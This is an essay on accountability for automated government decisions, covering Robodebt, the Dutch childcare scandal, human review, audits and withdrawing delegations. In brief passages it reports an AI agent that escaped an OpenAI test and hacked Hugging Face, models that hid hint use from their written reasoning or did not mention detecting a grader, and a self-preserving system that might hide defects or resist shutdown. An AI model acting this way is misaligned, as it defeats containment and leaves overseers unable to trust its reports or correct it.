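Deterrence is the hardest function of accountability to replace. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who could loosen an error check so that a failing simulation will finish. She knows that this could damage her career. An AI agent in her place may predict that the shortcut will hide a problem, but it has no career to protect. In what DeBardeleben calls the accountability asymmetry, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around the system, not on the component that chose the action.

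Nobody punishes an autopilot, but the law can hold its maker and the airline responsible. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but argues that because liability comes after the harm, an organisation has to turn it into controls that work beforehand, such as narrow permissions and independent approval of risky changes. He also warns against trying to make AI systems fear penalties, because a system trying to preserve itself might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

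The asymmetry matters less for hand-coded software than for agents. If a programmer sets an income threshold too low, the agency can deter the next such mistake by holding the programmer or her manager responsible. But an agent may take a harmful step that nobody chose. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben, however, rejects the claim that the agent had "gone rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. People had made those choices and could answer for them.

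### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover suspected overpayments of benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's yearly pay from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they could not, it demanded the money back.

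As with Michigan's wage averaging, a truthful report of no income could look false. An expert who advised the later inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this problem because the academic year and the tax year do not line up. The scheme also went back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

In four and a half years, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports.

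In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the government kept it going until November 2019. The government stopped it only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, found that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

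A Cabinet committee and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could have stopped the scheme much sooner, but officials did not give them the facts. The proposal that the committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In early 2017, the Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Royal Commission that later examined Robodebt found that the Ombudsman had been falsely told that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use, but she wrote in her preface that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

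Consequences for individuals came slowly and were limited. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate and began only in April 2025. In March 2026, it found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officers of another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission announced in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but agencies could discipline only those who still worked for them.

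The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and key admissions from its investigation would not have been admissible in a criminal trial. A body that compels people to explain themselves may therefore make them harder to punish. That conflict does not arise with software, because a program has no right against self-incrimination.

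The government settled a class action in 2020 for an amount usually valued at A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In 2025, after lawyers used the Royal Commission's evidence to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers funded both payments, so the people responsible paid nothing towards compensating the victims.

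Automation made it cheap to send out debt notices in bulk, but it did little to hide who was responsible. Anyone who knew the formula could have checked a debt with a pocket calculator. The people who knew that averaging was legally doubtful failed to tell those who could have stopped it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, part of which they had to pay themselves. For years, officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €12,000 and was €200 short on her share could have to repay all €12,000. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

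A machine-learning model helped to choose whom to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave applications a risk score, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why a score was high, so they could not have explained to a parent why they were investigating her and not her neighbour.

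But officials, not the model, wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld their reading of the law until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act. In 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament, the courts and the tax administration.

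The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, a much more visible consequence than any in Australia by then, but the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government. Prosecutors declined to investigate the tax administration, partly because the state is immune from prosecution for such acts.

Unlike the Australian program, the risk model did hide why officials singled out particular families. Using a simpler model or none would have removed that secrecy, but families would still have faced ruinous demands. Replacing the officials with software that applied the same rule would not have helped either.

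### Reasons and causes

Courts usually review a decision by reading the reasons given for it, so it matters whether those are the real reasons. People are often wrong about why they made a choice. Caputo cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had affected it. A claims examiner may be just as mistaken about why she refused an application, and if she expects an appeal, she may also write her reasons to withstand it.

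Language models have a similar weakness. Many write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

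Both models are now old, but newer ones also leave things out. Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that the model had detected a grader scoring it, which it did not mention. This suggests that a model's written reasons could be checked against its internal activity. Caputo hopes that courts will eventually rely on such checks, but he accepts that current techniques reveal only a little about how large models work.

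Investigators can also adapt the paired-file test for slant, which works on software but not on officials, by rerunning a single decision with one fact changed. Suppose a system refuses a disability claim and gives weak medical evidence as the reason. An investigator could run the file 100 times unchanged, 100 times with a stronger doctor's letter, and 100 times with the original letter but a different surname.

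| Version of the file | Refusals if the stated reason is accurate | Refusals if the surname is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 95 |
| Stronger doctor's letter | 10 | 94 |
| Different surname | 95 | 30 |

The test can mislead when a decision has two causes, each sufficient on its own. If the claimant's savings were also too high, a stronger letter would not change the result, even though the weak letter was a reason for refusal. The investigator would have to change both facts together. She also needs the exact model, instructions and documents that the agency used, but she may be unable to get the model if the supplier has withdrawn that version.

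Rerunning a decision shows what influenced it, but not whether the law allowed that influence. In Robodebt, the cause of each debt was obvious from the formula, and the dispute was about whether the formula was lawful.

### The scrutable state

Caputo's article is the most detailed recent proposal for holding agencies to account when they use AI. He argues that American government has faced a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for judges and voters to follow what they do. Courts have responded by checking agencies' procedures instead of their conclusions, and the procedures have multiplied. Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction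 to the rule.

Caputo thinks AI could ease the problem by making government more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it. For example, a court or a congressional office could ask an AI system which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, then check the answer against the agency's documents.

He would make three changes to the law. First, an agency that relies on an AI system would have to keep a dossier recording the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and changes, and the officials responsible for it. Second, the agency would have to give notice of any update that significantly altered outcomes or reasoning and explain the expected effects, because changing the model could amount to changing the rule. Third, if the agency had tested and monitored the system properly and obtained independent verification, a court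 would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

Caputo is most optimistic about using AI for routine decisions, such as whether to approve a benefit claim. He would not let AI settle contested questions of value, such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions, because officials could pass off a political choice as a technical result.

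Caputo himself raises the main objection, which is that he blames procedure for making government slow, yet the dossier and the audits would add more of it. He answers that one audit can cover many decisions. If an audit costs $1 million and the system decides a million claims a year, the audit adds $1 to each claim. But if the supplier updates the model ten times a year and each update needs a full audit, the cost rises to $10 a claim, or $1,000 a claim for a small programme that decides 10,000 a year. He accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the models.

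Other writers would object to relying on audits at all. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, reports a common complaint that AI cannot take part in the reason-giving that democracy requires. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), which appeared before Caputo's article, argues that in many cases a human should have to state the reasons for an automated decision and respond to the applicant's arguments. That would give the applicant someone to argue with, but it would add little if the official only reworded the model's explanation.

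Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, objects that audits and reviews examine results only after designers have decided what the system should optimise. Santoro wants legislators and agencies to set limits on what a system may optimise before it goes into use.

The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt was in effect an audit, and it cleared the scheme because officials had misled the investigators. Caputo's rule would not have bound a court to accept that conclusion, because the legality of averaging was a question of law, not a technical matter. But a favourable audit can discourage people from going to court. Auditors should therefore collect some facts themselves. If the investigators had compared the program's averages with a few hundred people's real payslips, they would not have needed to trust anyone's account of the legal advice.

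### Who has to appeal?

Appeals depend on the person affected noticing the mistake and having the time, money and evidence to contest it. Suppose an agency bills 100,000 people A$2,000 each for debts they don't owe. If 5% appeal, all successfully, and the rest pay, the agency still collects A$190 million. If it measured its error rate by the share of debts that a tribunal overturned, it would report 5% when the true rate was 100%.

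Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not routinely publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have become public.

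Many Dutch parents appealed, but until 2019 the highest court read the law the same way the officials did. An appeal does little to correct a wrong decision when the judge shares the official's mistake.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain in plain language how they use automated decisions, offer a clear route to review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It said the tribunal should publish first-level decisions that raise important legal points, and the department should alert its senior officials to them. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on suing for old debts and stopping recovery of a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

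AI could make it easier to appeal. Caputo suggests replacing standard refusal letters with individual explanations that tell the claimant which evidence was missing and what would help on appeal. But the agency would write the AI's instructions for those letters and could use them to discourage appeals. An independent body could test for this by checking whether people with strong cases appeal less often after receiving the new letters.

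Even with better letters, each claimant would still have to find the error alone. Once a tribunal has identified a fault in the software, the agency can search for everyone affected, as Michigan eventually did for people who had never appealed. The law could require this search whenever the reason for a successful appeal would apply to other cases. It should also make the agency prove that a debt exists before demanding repayment, because the agency can obtain employers' records far more easily than a former student can find her old payslips.

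### Can only people be responsible?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility for government decisions must rest with people who answer to elected officials. They reason that a bureaucracy controls its members through penalties and rewards. These work because people care about their freedom, income and standing, and nobody can switch that off. A developer can build a program that responds to penalties, but an operator or a hacker can remove that response at any time. In their view, deleting a faulty program is therefore not a punishment.

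If people treat an AI system as responsible anyway, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, in which responsibility disappears and the loss is hidden because the system seems able to bear it. They attribute this to poor design and consider it avoidable. Their framework requires an agency to keep clear and fair lines of human responsibility, make sure that the staff who use a system can verify that it works, and introduce AI only where it does not weaken the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability. Staff can verify a system without understanding how the model works internally. If a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can check the list against the documents.

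The fairness requirement matters because a clear line of responsibility can end at the wrong person. An agency could make a junior caseworker sign every decision and then blame her for errors she could not have detected. Schmitz and Bryson cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

One reply to the view that only people can be responsible is that institutions already answer for acts that no single person chose. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied how this happens. For example, three officials might decide whether a claimant meets three conditions by taking a majority vote on each.

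| | Lives in the country | Is unfit for work | Has low savings | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Official C | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grant |

Each of the three officials would refuse the claim, but the panel grants it. If the grant is wrong, it would be odd to say that nobody is responsible or to blame any one official for a result that all three opposed. The agency is responsible because it chose the voting procedure.

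This reply shows that responsibility does not always require an individual who chose the act, but it does not show that an AI system can be responsible. An agency can pay compensation from its budget, appear in court and lose its powers, and it employs people who care about its reputation. None of this is true of an AI system unless the law makes it so, and a law that did so could let the agency and the supplier escape liability. Schmitz and Bryson accept that accountability may rest with legal entities as well as individuals, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

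Holding only the agency responsible is not enough, because the people who make the choices may lose nothing, as the Robodebt settlements show. The agency should compensate people and correct the fault whoever caused it, and a named senior official should answer for the decision to use the system. She could not be expected to explain every output, but she could explain what the system was for, who had tested it and what legal advice she had received. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process.

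## Does a human reviewer make an AI decision safer?

Many agencies that use an AI system also have a person review each case and approve or override the system's output. This review is meant to combine the system's consistency across similar cases with a person's ability to notice applicants whose circumstances fit no category and to take responsibility for the result.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on human oversight to make algorithmic decisions safer. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. The documents rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

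### What a reviewer needs

Review can improve a decision only under certain conditions.

- The reviewer needs information that does not come from the system. Michigan's fraud investigators often worked from the same wage averages as the computer, so they repeated its errors.
- She needs enough time to read the file.
- She needs the skill to decide the case herself. This can fade, because people who mostly watch a machine get less practice.
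- She needs the authority to change the result.
- She must not suffer for using that authority. If an override takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, but approval takes one click, a tired caseworker will approve.

Making reviewers answer for their decisions can still help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study of child-protection staff, cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice, while having to answer to others made them rely on it less. The study does not recommend a procedure, but an agency could require reasons for a random sample of approvals as well as for overrides, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice.

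Spotting an algorithm's mistakes is hard for human reviewers, even under good conditions. As Green points out, agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

### Can people tell when the system is wrong?

People can follow automated advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion. Green cites examples of both. Police officers using live facial recognition in London judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, usually with worse results.

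Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants the same prediction but attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants showed this tendency to about the same extent with both kinds of adviser.

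The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The null results on automation bias also don't rule out excessive deference, because people who defer no more to an algorithm than to an expert may still defer too much to both.

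The best evidence that human reviewers help comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the child-welfare tool display wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had details of the call reporting the concern and could look up the family's history, so they probably had better independent information than most reviewers do.

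Explaining the system's reasoning may not help reviewers catch its mistakes. Green reports experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In another experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Most of this research concerns scores and alerts, and the danger may be greater with a language model's fluent justifications.

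A more promising method is for the official to record a provisional decision before seeing the system's. Green cites evidence that this can improve results. But this method takes about as long as deciding the case unaided, so it eliminates most of the savings from using the system.

### Someone else to blame

A recommendation can also change an official's decision without telling her anything new. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state kept the same risk formula but began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that just before the change, about 90% of cases fell into these two groups, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money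 bail.

After the change, such lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, and this could explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. With this taken into account, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although the risk level could have given judges almost no information about them.

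Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a needless detention stays hidden. Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance of trouble and weighs the blame for it at 10 and the harm of money bail at 1.5. The expected blame from release is 2, so she sets bail. If the recommendation halves the blame, the expected blame falls to 1 and she releases him, although her view of his risk is the same. The results fit this account, but the study did not measure judges' fear of blame directly.

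In Kentucky, the shift served the legislature's purpose. Elsewhere, the same incentive could lead an official to approve a recommendation she thinks is wrong, because she can blame the system if the decision turns out badly. Albright also cites research by Hausman on American immigration officials, whose release rate fell by 50% after they stopped receiving recommendations to release people. The underlying risk predictions changed at the same time, so the cause of that drop is less clear.

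### How many errors can reviewers catch?

Suppose an AI system makes 12,000 decisions a week and gets 5% of them, or 600, wrong. The agency has 20 reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week checking files, or 600 hours in total. If they spend longer on each file, they catch a larger share of the errors in the files they check, but they check fewer files. The catch rates in the table are invented.

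| Files per hour | Share of files checked | Share of errors caught in those files | Errors left | Error rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 480 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 25% | 70% | 495 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 546 | 4.6% |
| 5, riskiest files first | 25% | 70% | 348 | 2.9% |

The last row assumes that the agency can pick out a quarter of the files that contains 60% of the errors. Choosing the right files helps much more here than changing the pace.

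Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of files that reviewers must check to reach a target when they cannot pick out the risky ones:

(target accuracy − system's accuracy) / (system's error rate × share of errors caught).

To cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, reviewers would have to check about 86% of the files (0.03 / (0.05 × 0.7)). At five files an hour, this would take 69 people instead of 20. Reviewers could not reach 1% even if they checked every file, because they miss 30% of the errors in the files they check, which would leave an error rate of 1.5%.

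These figures also assume that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If the reviewers who skim all 12,000 files do this to just 1% of the correct decisions, they add 114 errors while removing 120. If the system made errors in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers would do more harm than good, removing 24 errors and adding about 119.

### How a good record can hide a poor model

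An agency will overrate an AI system if it judges the system by decisions that reviewers have already corrected. Azevedo calls this masking. In one of his examples, a system is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final decisions are right. An agency that saw only the 90% might drop the reviewers, and then a third of its decisions would be wrong. Azevedo's evidence comes from theory and simulations, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewed work, including a junior official's drafts.

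Counting how often reviewers override the AI doesn't show whether they are checking its decisions carefully. If reviewers change 1% of decisions, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving files without reading them. Some of the guidance Green examined would treat very frequent agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. But reviewers who felt they had to disagree more often could respond by changing good decisions.

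A better approach would be to keep the system's original outputs and plant some files with known errors in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably catch roughly 70% of similar real ones. If they also correct 420 real errors, the system probably made about 600. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, which is hard if nobody yet knows what the system gets wrong.

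### When review becomes an excuse

Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for jobseekers, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a score has no use if it may not change any sentence.

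Human review can also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to use the system had far more control over the risk than the investigators did.

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For others, the agency would have to show that the algorithm had passed rigorous, open tests. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to show that they could do the job, through experiments first with lay people and then with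 practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring overrides afterward.

Green is right to put the burden of proof on an agency that offers human review as a safeguard. But when a decision requires a lot of discretion, or the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave the decision to officials by default, without making them pass a similar test. It would be fairer to test officials alone, the system alone and the two together on the same files, since the combination may be worse than either. Green accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion.

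### Australia's aged-care tool

In Australia, trained people assess older applicants for home care but cannot change the funding level that software assigns. During a home visit, an assessor enters details about the applicant's mobility, cognition and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool turns these details into scores and places the applicant in one of eight funding classes, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The national audit office, ANAO, describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the health department insists that it is not AI.

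HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the result. They lost this power on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) states that nobody may override an ongoing home-support classification to a higher or lower one. The official who approves the assessment can send the questionnaire back for review, but only once.

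Staff can therefore question the answers but not the outcome. An assessor who disagrees with the outcome may be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool produces the one they think is right. This would be harder to detect than an open override and would make the data less reliable.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned agencies in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) to be willing to check automated decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials override the system's result with their own decision when it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex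 cases.

The Senate passed an opposition bill for a human override although the government voted against it, and the minister promised his own mechanism for human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In November, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government expects to begin allowing reviews in exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the tool in the first half of that year.

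Nobody has yet established how often the tool is wrong, so it is unclear how much an override would improve accuracy. The Ombudsman did not test the tool's clinical accuracy, and the department's 22,000 trials used earlier versions. The department argues that standard results distribute limited funds consistently, and unrestricted overrides could make an applicant's funding depend on which assessor visited.

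Still, unlike many reviewers, these assessors have met the applicant and collected the evidence themselves. Refusing them any authority wastes that knowledge. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors override the decision if they give written reasons and a second official agrees. The department could publish how often this happens and for whom. If many overrides involved people with dementia, for example, it could correct the rule for everyone instead of leaving each assessor to work around it.

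### Other ways to use the same people

The agency with 600 hours of reviewing time could spend 150 of them on random audits. At two files an hour, auditors could decide 300 files a week from the original evidence without seeing the system's answers. After four weeks, they could estimate an error rate of about 5% to within roughly 1.2 percentage points. The audits would correct few individual decisions but would measure the system's own accuracy, which ordinary review hides. They therefore suit decisions where mistakes are easy to undo.

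Reviewers could spend the other 450 hours giving second opinions on 2,250 flagged files, at five an hour. The agency could flag a file when the system's confidence is low, when a second model gives a different answer, or when the applicant disputes a fact. These flags would miss mistakes that the system makes with high confidence, and a second model will often make the same ones. The random audits would show how common those mistakes are.

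An agency could also reverse the roles, so that officials decide and an AI system flags the decisions it would have made differently. Suppose officials get 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the system flags 60 of those along with 90 correct ones. The officials could then find up to 60 errors by rechecking 150 files. They would also have formed their own view before seeing any advice.

Automated checks can change officials' behaviour too. Albright cites research by David Almog and colleagues (2024) on tennis umpires after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule their line calls. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but they also called more balls in, so they wrongly called fewer balls out but wrongly called more balls in. A benefits official who feared a public correction might similarly avoid the errors that the system detects best, even if other errors do more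 harm. Telling her privately first when the system's result differs from hers could reduce that pressure.

When AI checks officials' decisions, the officials still spend time making them. This arrangement makes most sense where officials must meet the person in any case, as in a bail hearing or a home-care assessment.

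## Can the decision right be taken back?

Reversing a delegation can mean undoing one decision, correcting whoever made it, or withdrawing the decision right. An agency can switch off its AI system and carry on working if its officials still decide cases, but not if it has let them go.

Whether anyone can undo a single decision depends mostly on what was decided. An agency can refund a debt it collected by mistake, but it cannot give a defendant back the months he spent in jail, whether a judge or a program put him there. Correcting the decider tends to be easier with software, because one repair fixes a recurring fault in every later case, whereas an official may need months of retraining. Taking back the decision right is hard when no one else is ready to take over the work. A city can move parking permits from one clerk to another in an afternoon, but it needs another office before it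 can take them away from the whole permit office or from a program that replaced it.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

Suppose a government is considering a delegation that would last five years. There is an 80% chance that it will gain the public $10 million every year, and a 20% chance that it will lose the public $50 million every year. Nobody can tell in advance which it will be, but the first year will show. If the government cannot end the delegation early, the expected result in millions is

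0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 250 = −10.

If it can end the delegation after one bad year, the expected result is

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = +30.

In the second case, the power to withdraw adds $40 million in value and makes delegating worth the risk, even though the delegate is no better. Most of that value disappears if withdrawal is slow.

| Bad years before the delegation ends | Expected result ($ million) |
|---|---|
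| 1 | +30 |
| 2 | +20 |
| 3 | +10 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −10 |

Some of the delay comes before anyone acts on the problem, as when Michigan's MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for 22 months. The rest comes from finding a replacement. If the government spots the problem after a year but needs three more to rebuild the team it dismissed, there will be four bad years and the expected result will be zero. It would have been worth spending up to $30 million to keep a team that could take over at once.

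### How long agencies last

Governments also find it hard to withdraw power from human institutions. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that about 85% of the US federal agencies he had identified from 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002) objects in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies, because it left out any created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Lewis followed 426 agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

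Agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents gained power. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) found that agencies were most at risk of ending about five years after they were created.

However, Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function had all changed, even if some of its staff and tasks continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an authority it has taken on by law. Governments therefore replace institutions fairly often but seldom take the decision right back. Agencies that use AI could likewise change suppliers every few years but never return to deciding cases themselves.

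### Delegations that are meant to last

Sometimes a society wants a delegation to be hard to revoke. A government that controls interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election to raise employment. If firms and workers expect this, firms will raise prices and workers will demand higher wages in advance, so the country gets more inflation without a lasting gain in jobs. Few people will believe a government's promise not to cut rates for this reason if the finance minister can overrule the central bank at any time. Many countries therefore protect the bank by law from being overruled in this way. They protect judges for a similar reason, because a government that could dismiss a judge could influence her rulings.

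American legislators have tried to protect ordinary agencies too, by giving agency heads fixed terms and writing specific job qualifications into law, as *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* describes.

Protecting a delegate from removal makes sense only if the principal's interference would do more harm than a bad delegate who is hard to remove. That may be true of a central bank with a long record, but it is much less likely for an AI system that an agency has used for a year. There is still good reason to stop a minister from changing a procurement system's settings just before a tender. The law can do this by making the settings hard to change while keeping the system easy to stop. Even central bankers leave when their terms expire, whereas an AI system can stay in place indefinitely unless someone sets an end date.

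### Stopping a system and replacing it

An administrator can cut off an AI system's access to case files within minutes, much faster than any government can close a benefits office. But claims keep arriving after the system stops. Suppose the system decided all 12,000 claims that arrive each week, and the remaining staff can decide only 2,000. The backlog will grow by 10,000 a week and reach 100,000 after ten weeks. A minister who expects this may prefer to leave a faulty system running.

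Contracts and data also make it harder to take a decision back from an AI system. The agency may owe the supplier for the rest of the contract term. Case records may be in a format that only the supplier's software can read. The agency may also have redesigned its forms around the system, so they no longer ask for what an official would need to know. Michigan kept MiDAS even after it stopped the automatic fraud findings.

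### Do people lose the skill?

Staff who remain may also forget how to do the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. The study looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a relative fall of about 21%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

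A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
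|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points after the AI was removed, so the trial does not rule out a smaller loss than the Polish one. The AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, and they may have relied on it less.

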